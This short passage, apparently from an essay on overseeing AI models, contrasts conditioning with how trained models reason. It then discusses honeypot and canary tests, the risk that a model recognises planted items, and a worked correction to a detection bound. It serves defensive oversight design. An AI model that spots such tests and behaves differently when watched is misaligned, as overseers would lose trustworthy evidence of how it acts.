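Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that training a neural network is gradual and driven by errors, much like conditioning, but that what the training produces "is not itself associationist". When it runs, a trained model does something closer to reasoning. Lessons from conditioning may therefore help in designing training, but they are a poor guide to how the trained model will behave when tested.

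The rats took weeks of unrewarded searches to stop responding on hoed ground, but a model may have read about honeypots and canaries before its first job and could recognize a test the first time it sees one. Staff should assume that the model knows the whole plan and keep only the items, the keys and the random draws secret. If fresh copies can recognize 30% of the planted items as planted, a cautious overseer would count the 60 held-out positives as 42, which raises the clean-week bound from 4.9% to 6.9%. The 100 real reports don't need this correction, because staff draw them at random after the model has finished.
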